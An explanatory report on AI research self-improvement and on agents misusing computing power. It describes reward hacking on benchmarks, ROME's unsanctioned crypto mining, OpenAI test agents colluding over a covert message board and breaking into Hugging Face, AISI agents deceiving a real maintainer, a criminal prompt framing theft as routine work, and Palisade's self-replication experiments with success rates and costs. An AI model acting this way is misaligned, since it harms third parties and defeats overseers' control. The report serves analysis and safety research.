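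Rank and colleagues caught some agents cheating by training on the test questions, submitting a model that somebody else had already post-trained, or using API keys they had found to generate training data without permission. Another AI model checked each run for forbidden training data and substituted models, and flagged runs received the base model's score. Without such a check, a self-improvement loop could keep a change that relied on cheating because it scored highest.

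As with autoresearch, the agent trains a separate model, so GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't become more capable when a 4-billion-parameter model learns to call functions. An agent could apply the same methods to an open model like the one it runs on, but none of these results show that the retrained model would be better at research.

### What $10,000 of computing power buys

Suppose an agent has $10,000 and pays $2.50 per H100-hour, the lower end of the range that Rank and colleagues assume. It can rent 4,000 GPU-hours. An H100 can carry out roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training programs typically reach perhaps 40% of that. The total is then:

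4,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second ≈ 6 × 10²¹ operations

This would buy a lot of computing power for someone who has a narrow task and can wait for results. It would pay for 48,000 five-minute experiments, 400 attempts at a PostTrainBench task, or training a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 140 billion tokens, assuming six operations per parameter per token.

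That is very little compared with what training a frontier model takes. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, or nearly 100,000 times as much. At $2.50 an hour, that would cost almost $900 million. This figure leaves out most of the work, because developers run many experiments before the final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024.

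An agent that rents its own GPUs could therefore adapt an open model or search for better training methods, but it couldn't train a rival to the leading models without an enormous amount of money. Better methods would lower the price. According to another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, pre-training methods have been improving about threefold a year. At that rate, making up a factor of 100,000 would take more than ten years, and the leading models would have improved by then.

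### The next frontier model

The self-improvement loop that matters most for AI progress runs inside the companies that already have the hardware. Their agents help build the next model, which then runs the agents that take over the work. People still direct much of this work.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff copied short pieces of code from a chatbot in 2023, and by 2025 agents were writing whole files. The amount of code each engineer added to Anthropic's software rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues take from the same publication. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

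More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, since some of it may be code nobody would have bothered to write before. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. When Anthropic asked 18 people whether three more months of work on the harness would let Mythos Preview replace an entry-level researcher, four said yes.

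OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from near zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. That $600 equals four hours of a researcher's pay at the $150 an hour that METR uses. Willison guesses that the jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

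These numbers are strong evidence that researchers find the agents useful, but they measure the inputs to research rather than its results. The 100-fold increase may also be less dramatic than it sounds, because OpenAI didn't disclose the starting share. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in tests, recent models beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem but rarely succeed at complicated debugging.

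### When one gain leads to a larger one

Every useful research tool speeds up the next round of research a little. Cunningham and eight other economists ask when this effect becomes strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps accelerating even if developers stop adding people and chips. Fully automating research isn't enough to produce it, because the difficulty of finding good ideas may grow faster than the AIs' research ability.

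Their condition depends on three numbers.

| Symbol | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| r | Percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort | 1 |
| k | Points gained on a capability index when algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold | 6.5 |
| u | Proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index | Unknown |

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. If a new method halves the computing power needed, efficiency doubles. Research effort combines the work of people and AI agents with the computing power used for experiments. The capability index, from Epoch AI, combines results from many tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on it than Opus 4.7.

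Progress sustains its own acceleration if r × k × u is greater than 1. With r = 1 and k = 6.5, u has to be above about 0.15, which means one extra point of capability has to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose researchers find a method that makes training 10% more efficient. The next model gains about 0.6 points. If each point adds 9% to research effort, effort rises by almost 6%, and the extra research makes training almost 6% more efficient. If each point adds 20%, the second efficiency gain is 13%, larger than the first. The table continues both cases, leaving out all other sources of progress.

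| Round | Efficiency gain if u = 0.09 | Efficiency gain if u = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 13% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 17% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 31% |

With u at 0.09, the gains shrink each round and add up to about 26%, more than twice the original 10%. A loop below the threshold can therefore speed up AI progress considerably, but it can't keep accelerating by itself. With u at 0.20, each round brings a bigger gain than the last until one of the three numbers changes.

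Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the current value of u. They take the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported and assume there was little or no gain when Claude Code came out in February 2025. The best Claude model improved by 16 points between then and Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages about 9% a point, below the 15% threshold. To average 15%, AI would have had to make research about nine times as productive.

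### Doubts about the estimate

The formula's answer depends on which estimate of efficiency growth is used. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because research effort and the efficiency of pre-training have both roughly tripled each year. They also list an estimate that efficiency has grown tenfold a year when post-training and everything else are included. That would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, so 9% would be enough. The gain of 1.4 to 2 times from METR's survey, however, works out at only 2% to 4% a point, which is too low in either case.

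An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four would have added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think u is probably rising. In their note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

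Phil Trammell, another of the economists, has argued separately that progress could be slow even after AI takes over all the research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites his July 2026 report for Epoch AI, whose title gives "parallelization constraints" as the reason. A million AI researchers can't finish a project a million times faster if each experiment has to wait for the result of the one before.

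The models might also improve only at tasks where results are easy to measure. The formula requires AI to get better at AI research, but not at medicine or management. Agents are good at problems where a computer can score each attempt within minutes, so they could speed up parts of AI research while making little difference elsewhere. There is also a limit to how much they can improve some of those parts. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's full speed, an agent can at most double the program's speed on that chip.

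### How scarce computing power limits the loop

More capable agents can think of more experiments, but they still need GPUs to run them. Suppose a research project takes 40 days of thinking and programming and 60 days of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and programming ten times faster, the project takes 64 days instead of 100. Even if the thinking and programming took no time, the project would still take 60 days. In the formula, u falls as waiting for experiments takes up a larger share of the work.

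It is unclear how much this matters. One of the NanoGPT contestants told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." But a NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, while a useful experiment on a frontier model can cost millions of dollars. Agents might also need less computing power if they chose better experiments or tested ideas on smaller models first. Cunningham and colleagues say that earlier research on how far extra researchers can replace extra computing power was inconclusive.

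Better methods may also need bigger training runs before they improve a model. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which a model's capability equals the computing power used in training multiplied by the smaller of two numbers, the efficiency of the methods and that same computing power. With 100 units of computing power, doubling efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. They don't claim that AI training works like this, but they cite evidence that past improvements helped large models more than small ones.

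The world's supply of computing power for AI doubles about every seven months, and more capable models bring in money to buy more. This second loop is slower because chip factories, power stations and data centres take time to build. Local opposition can also stop construction, and developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Forecasters disagree about how the self-improvement loop will turn out. In a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and experienced forecasters 8%, that the growth rate of effective computing power (chips and better methods combined) would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. The two predictions are compatible, since a system could build its successor no faster than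 people do.

The companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing more data, especially on how much of their research budget goes to running agents. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest an experiment that gives research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power. As a cheaper alternative, they propose asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

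## Cases in which agents took or misused computing power

Most of the agents in these experiments used the GPUs researchers gave them for the work they were assigned. A few broke the rules, like those that Rank and colleagues caught using API keys the agents had found. Larger cases are also known, and in the most serious one, agents ran programs on another company's servers.

| Case | Who supplied the access | The agent's task | What the agent did | Who noticed | Known cost |
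|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted course platform | The operator | Remove duplicate cloud machines | Deleted the live database | The operator | About a day without the data, and a higher support bill |
| Criminal mining agent | Criminals, using other people's AI models | Break into servers and mine cryptocurrency | Unclear, because only its instructions are known | Symantec, through a decoy | Unknown |
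| ROME | A team linked to Alibaba | Programming tasks | Mined cryptocurrency on training GPUs | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Lost GPU time, with no figure given |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Hacking exercises | Broke into Hugging Face and ran programs there | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Rebuilt systems, replaced credentials and halted research |
| UK test runs | The UK's AI Security Institute | Break into a simulated network | Targeted real people and organisations online | The institute's security team | No harm found |

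### An operator's mistake

In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, described on his blog how Claude Code deleted the platform's database. He was moving a second website to Amazon's cloud and, to save a few dollars a month, put it in the same setup as the course platform, although Claude had advised keeping them separate.

Grigorev used a program called Terraform, which keeps a file listing everything it manages in the cloud. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of what already existed and started creating duplicates. He asked the agent to remove the duplicates, and then gave it the old file. The agent ran a command that deletes everything on the list, which now included the live platform, two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy and restored the data about a day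 later.

The agent had permission to do all of this. Grigorev had given it the account and the file and asked it to delete things, and he blamed himself for relying on it too much. The servers were ordinary, but an agent with the same permissions could also delete a rented GPU machine and the model on it.

### A criminal agent that mines cryptocurrency

Criminals can also use an agent to steal computing power. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an AI model left open to the internet. In the summer of 2026, a group of attackers mistook the decoy for a working model and sent it their agent's complete instructions, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026).

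The instructions tell the model to look for vulnerable servers, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. Mining means doing calculations for a cryptocurrency's network in return for new coins. The agent has about 74 tools and may take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person.

This agent would take computing power from two groups of victims. The first owns the AI models that plan the attacks and pays for the GPU time or model calls. The second owns the servers that the agent breaks into and uses for mining. Using a victim's model also protects the attackers, because an AI company that noticed the abuse would ban the victim's account.

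A commercial model might refuse to take part, so the instructions describe stealing passwords as ordinary development work. They also tell the model to play a companion who is devoted to the operator and would see refusing as a betrayal. It's unclear whether this would persuade a current model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* notes that the decoy didn't run any of the attackers' tools. The instructions are therefore evidence of what the attackers planned, but not of how many servers they infected.

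The decoy received a second request a day later, from a different address. It contained a hidden script that installs a program for mining Monero, a cryptocurrency that ordinary processors can mine, so the victims wouldn't need a GPU. The script seems to target servers connected to cameras.

This agent would be doing what its operators want, although Fadilpašić (2026) calls it "rogue" in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. The operators don't strictly need an agent. *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*, from Tom's Hardware, describes mining software that has spread since April 2026, mostly to servers that appear to run outdated AI programs. Nothing in that article suggests that an AI agent was involved. Using an agent probably helps mainly because the operator needs less skill, which is also Symantec's view.

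### ROME: mining on training GPUs

Nobody seems to have told the ROME agent to mine cryptocurrency. A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba built ROME, a model for programming agents, and trained it partly through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. ROME could run commands on machines that the team had meant to isolate.

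*Let It Flow*, the team's technical report, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic came from attempts to reach the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker.

The violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team compared their times with records of the model's activity and found that they coincided with particular attempts in which the agent had run code. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself, though the tasks neither asked for nor required them. It had used some of the GPUs for mining and, in one instance, had also opened a connection to an outside address through which someone could have controlled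 the machine.

The comparison is good evidence that the agent's commands caused the traffic, but weaker evidence of where the agent got the idea. Sceptics have suggested that an employee was mining on the side, or that an outsider had planted instructions for the agent to find. The second is hard to rule out from the published account, because the team built many of its tasks from public code and developer forums. The agent could have got both the idea and the software from a project that contained a mining program.

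Miners normally send their earnings to a wallet, so knowing who owned the wallet would help settle the question. The team doesn't mention a wallet in its account of the incident, and it doesn't quote the logs or give the number of GPUs, the amount mined or the cost. It says only that the mining took computing power away from training and raised expenses.

The case became widely known in March 2026 through articles such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). Some of the coverage went beyond the evidence. Oramas (2026) wrote in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* that ROME had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. The team's account contains no such reasoning by the model. The team calls the mining an "instrumental" side effect of training, meaning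 that the agent did it as a means to something else, but doesn't explain how cryptocurrency would help an agent fix a bug. The account also doesn't describe the model moving to another machine, so Axios' "freed itself" is an exaggeration.

The team responded by creating training examples in which an agent encounters a security risk and avoids it. These examples might well help, but they don't explain why the mining started.

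### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The case involving OpenAI's agents is far better documented. In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work, according to its technical report of August 2026. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal store.

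Agents running on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be especially persistent, carried out most of the intrusion. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of the exercises were probably impossible, because the flaw in the program couldn't be used in the way the exercise required. No model has ever solved 198 of the exercises, or 22% of the set. These 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another.

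The agents weren't supposed to be able to talk to each other, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had used the software store as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent became a coordinator and gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

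Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise. They thought this was no use, because they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flag. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have included such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without breaking into anything. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for the solutions themselves.

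Between July 10 and July 13, the agents got further into Hugging Face's systems by using flaws in them and login details that the company's customers had exposed online. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, gained administrator access to a cluster, and copied four private collections of code. They also took over a program that a customer was running at the cloud company Modal and launched part of the attack from there.

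The agents took computing power from other companies. According to OpenAI, they used it to reach data and pass on results, not to train or run a model.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier.

| Date (2026) | What agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–13 | Tried to reach the internet through the software store, and left notes there for other agents | Later reconstructed these events from its records |
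| May 26 | Reached the internet | A team noticed some of this around the same time |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the store | Staff traced an alert to the hacking test but advised that it didn't have to stop |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the store until it stopped working | Took it offline, blocked the known flaws and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 8–9 | Set up a new message board and reached the internet through another flaw | Did not detect the danger |
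| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| July 19–20 | Took control of OpenAI's own research systems | Followed up an alert, found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the test |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the agents to the intrusion on July 20, after they had set off an alarm by attacking OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" earlier warning signs.

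OpenAI had to rebuild a compromised cluster and its storage, and on July 25 it stopped all work with the research model. It reports no effect on its customers' data. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they spent about $400,000 in free credits for AI models on analysing what had happened.

Their investigation was partly independent. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also didn't investigate the incidents in training or check OpenAI's own report, so the account of what happened in May comes from OpenAI alone.

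### The UK institute's runs on the open internet

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access from the start so that they could download tools as a human hacker would, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break out to reach the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. The filters that normally block hacking were off, as in OpenAI's tests.

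In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent looked up the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone questioned it in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

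Some of what the agents tried would have given them computing power that nobody had granted, though they weren't stealing GPUs. One sent files to strangers to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. A member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it on an isolated machine. Another agent left accounts and instructions online for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

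AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of July 28, when its general monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team ended all the runs within an hour, but the activity had started on July 25, and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked.

AISI also admits that errors in the test's instructions led agents in a number of runs to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge without going outside their limits. But some agents went outside their limits even when they had everything they needed. AISI hadn't told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet, because it had assumed that the models' safety training made such instructions unnecessary.

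AISI calls its evidence mixed on whether the agents knew that the people were real. An agent in a simulated network might reasonably think that everything it meets is part of the simulation. The 19 actions came mostly from one agent's long effort, so they are not 19 independent cases. AISI found no resulting harm and no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. A second testing organisation disclosed its own incidents on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

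### Training or careless isolation?

People disagree about what caused these incidents. One view is that they result from how agents are trained. More machines, passwords and money make many tasks easier, so an agent rewarded only for finishing its task may learn to take them without permission. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

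OpenAI's records provide the best evidence for this view. After the incident, the company reviewed how it had trained the models involved and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not read. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent took full control of the machine and used it to change the time, and training again rewarded it.

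The research model also tried to probe the systems around it more often as one of its training runs progressed. Agents were more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. This would be expected if an agent tries the permitted methods first and looks for others when those fail.

In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security of their isolated machines was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of an OpenAI advisory council, attributes the Hugging Face attack to negligence, not to a super-capable AI going rogue. This view is close to Newport's objection to the whole idea of rogue agents.

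Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, told the podcast ChinaTalk that better isolation and people watching the agents would have been enough to stop these incidents. Much in the timeline supports this view. OpenAI had given many agents the same login to the software store, which let them leave notes for one another without breaking in. Its staff let a test continue after an alert, and the incident responders didn't realise what the message board meant. AISI had open internet access and no live monitoring.

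OpenAI also found that the agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems in the test when they had the harness and standing instructions from its commercial products. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe. But if the result holds up, OpenAI could have avoided most of the danger by choosing a different set-up.

Negligence explains why the agents could get out, but not why they tried. In the UK runs, AISI tested several models on the same challenge. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. If weak security were the only cause, the rates should have been more similar. The comparison has flaws, since some agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind, and the weaker models may have been unable to do as much.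 Still, it suggests that the choice of model matters as well as how well it is isolated.

Good security may also become harder to provide. OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about in early July, but the agents got out through one that nobody had known about. Saxe expects that today's containment measures won't be enough in a year. Other researchers argue that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

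The two explanations are compatible, and Misra's argument combines them. He says the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it. OpenAI's review largely supports this, tracing the message board to training in which agents got better results by working together through an official tool. The remaining disagreement is partly about what "trained" means. OpenAI didn't intend to teach its agents to break into other companies, but its training rewarded smaller versions of the same behaviour. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company now regards the intrusion as a failure of alignment (giving a model the goals its developers intended) as much as of security.

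People on both sides also tend to agree that the agents weren't malicious. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune added that the models may not have considered their work cheating. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their task, which is evidence against Fortune's suggestion. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Schneier (2026) calls such actions "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want.

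None of these cases clearly shows an agent collecting computing power for later use. The agents at Hugging Face took what seemed useful for one test. ROME comes closer because mining had nothing to do with its tasks, but this also makes the mining harder to explain as a result of rewards for finishing those tasks. There is therefore strong evidence that agents will misuse resources to complete a task, but weak evidence that they want resources in general.

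More research could show how much of this comes from training. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar incidents. It also suggests removing parts of the training data and checking whether the behaviour changes. If a model that was not rewarded for cheating in training stayed within its limits, even on an impossible exercise and a badly secured machine, that would be good evidence that training was the main cause.

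## Copying an agent onto rented or stolen machines

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that any of these agents self-replicated, meaning that it set up a working copy of itself on another machine. Such a copy could keep running after the operator shut down the original. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from new technologies, described to Gulf News a scenario in which an agent contacts a cloud provider and finds a way to run on hardware its developer doesn't control. "They can't unplug you," he said, because the agent pays its own bills or the people paying don't know it's there. It could then spread by breaking into other machines or by obtaining money, such as Bitcoin.

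An agent that rents a GPU must still transfer itself there, so Aguirre's scenario depends on what the agent can transfer. It could copy its own model, install a different model instead, or copy only the harness and instructions and leave the model where it is.

### What each kind of copy needs

An agent that runs on Claude or GPT would have to steal the weights from the developer before it could copy its own model. It would then need somewhere to run them. The open model GLM-5.2, for example, has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than 1 TB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Just holding that much data would take at least 13 H100s, which would cost $32.50 an hour at $2.50 per GPU, or $23,400 for 30 days.

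John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, considers an AI takeover of the internet unlikely any time soon because, he told Gulf News, today's smartest models need massive data centres and very little of the world's hardware could host them. That seems to overstate what a single copy needs. A company needs most of its hardware to serve millions of customers at once, and two machines with eight H100 GPUs each could hold GLM-5.2. But the leading closed models may be several times larger, and almost anyone would notice a stranger using a whole rack of their GPUs.

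Small open models are much easier to move. Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, runs on one A100 GPU. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of an A100 at $1 to $2 an hour. An agent that already runs on Qwen can copy itself completely. An agent that runs on GPT could install Qwen on a rented machine and give it the same harness and goal. The new agent would be less capable, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a copy. That matters less to someone trying to stop the original task, because the new agent could continue it.

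Copying only the harness is even easier. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, gives the example of Alice, who uses a free program called OpenClaw to run an agent named BobClaw. She tells it to copy itself to the cloud company DigitalOcean. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her login to create a server, installs OpenClaw there, copies over the text files that define its personality, and starts the new agent. The files total about 50 KB, so they transfer in less than a second, and the server doesn't need a GPU.

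| What the agent copies | Amount of data | Hardware | Cost per hour | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own large model | 1 TB or more | At least 13 H100s | $32.50 or more | Weights that developers of closed models guard |
| Its own small open model | Tens of GB | One A100 | $1–2 | Weights that anyone can download |
| An open-weight substitute | Tens of GB to 119 GB | One A100 or two H100s | $1–8 | Weights that anyone can download |
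| Only the harness and instructions | About 50 KB | A small server | Often free, plus the model calls | An account or key for the model |

The model calls could cost less than renting an A100. In the PostTrainBench example, they cost about 46 cents an hour, though the agent spent most of its time waiting for training runs. A harness-only copy can therefore be cheaper and more capable than one that runs Qwen on a rented GPU. But it doesn't fit Aguirre's scenario, because the model's developer can still close the account. If all the copies share one API key, cancelling it stops them all, unless they can switch to another provider or an open model.

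### Palisade Research's experiment

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, reported more than 1,000 runs in which agents tried to break into another machine and copy themselves onto it.

Most runs used two isolated environments on one GPU server. One contained the agent and a set of model weights, and the other ran a website with a deliberate security flaw. The agent received a single prompt telling it to break into the other environment, find login details, and install a complete copy of the model and harness there. It could run any command without approval. Air and colleagues counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

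Agents running on open models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT agents couldn't copy theirs, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters.

| Model running the agent | Runs | Refusals | Success, refusals excluded | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
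| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues exclude refusals because they want to measure what the models can do. This makes sense for open models, because anyone can train them not to refuse. For a closed model such as GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time, the rate across all runs, including refusals, is also relevant. But refusals weren't reliable, since the Qwen models often agreed when the prompt described the same task as a security contest or a safety test.

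The older Claude models were already good at breaking in. Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 runs in which it didn't refuse, and started the software that runs the model in 26 of them, but it got a working copy in only six. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 runs and got a working copy in 29. Most of the improvement was in installing the model. That skill also matters on rented machines, where the customer gets a login and doesn't have to break in.

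The runs in which the agent had already taken control of the machine give a rough idea of how an agent might do on a rented one. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 83% of these runs, Qwen3.6-27B in 57% and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 30%. Air and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues in which an older 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with direct access to the target copied itself in 70% of attempts. Installing a copy therefore no longer seems to be much of an obstacle, at least for agents that use a small open model.

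### A chain across four machines

A copy is more dangerous if it can make further copies. To test whether agents could do this across several servers, Air and colleagues rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and put a website with a different security flaw on each of the last three. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with one prompt. The agent broke into the American machine, installed its model and harness, and passed on the prompt. The new copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy there did the same to the Indian one. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, with no human help. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

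The chain shows that this can happen, but not how often. If each copy had a 33% chance of success, as in the single-step runs, about one attempt in 27 would produce three successes in a row. In a separate test with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, where each step started from an earlier success, agents produced a working copy in 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals.

Palisade also built an online simulator that extrapolates from the measured speeds and success rates. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes one scenario in which Opus produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours. That means the number of copies doubles about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit because the simulator assumes an endless supply of targets. If each copy ran the larger Qwen model on two H100s, as in the experiment, the copies would need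 26,000 poorly protected GPUs. The simulator also seems to give each copy Opus's success rate, but in the experiment Opus left behind a Qwen model, which is much worse at making the next copy.

### What the experiment left out

Air and colleagues told the agents to replicate, so the results don't show whether an agent would try to on its own. The researchers also named each target in the prompt. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find machines reachable over the internet that have a suitable GPU and a flaw it can exploit. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle.

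The targets were also deliberately weak. Each had one fairly simple flaw and none of the defences companies normally add. The website also stored the machine's login details. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He still thought the research was valuable, and said it was probably the first time an AI model had copied itself to a new server in this way.

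O'Reilly also argued that sending 100 GB across a company's network for each copy would attract attention. This objection is weaker for rented machines, where customers download large models all the time. In the experiment, some agents downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of sending the weights from one machine to the other, although the prompt hadn't suggested this.

Renting removes the need to find a vulnerable machine, but it adds steps that Palisade didn't test. The agent needs an account, a way to pay, and enough income to keep paying. It may also have to get past identity checks, though these are light at many providers.

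### The UK institute's tests

AISI has tested some of these missing steps. Its benchmark, RepliBench, divides self-replication into obtaining weights, obtaining computing power or the money for it, installing a copy, and keeping the copy running. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing a financial service's identity checks. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%. By summer 2025, two leading models were above 60%.

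In AISI's tests, the models did best at getting computing power and money, and worse at installing copies and keeping them running. Palisade's results suggest that installation has improved since then, because Opus 4.5 came out after those tests and Opus 4.6 was about five times as successful. The two sets of results can't simply be combined, because AISI scored the steps separately, and an agent would have to complete all of them in sequence without anyone stopping it. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time.

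AISI's tasks are also simplified versions of the real ones. An agent that can buy a server in a test may fail when a real provider's website asks for a code sent to a phone. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to without being told.

AISI found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. Its report covers models released up to October 2025, so it excludes the models behind the 2026 incidents.

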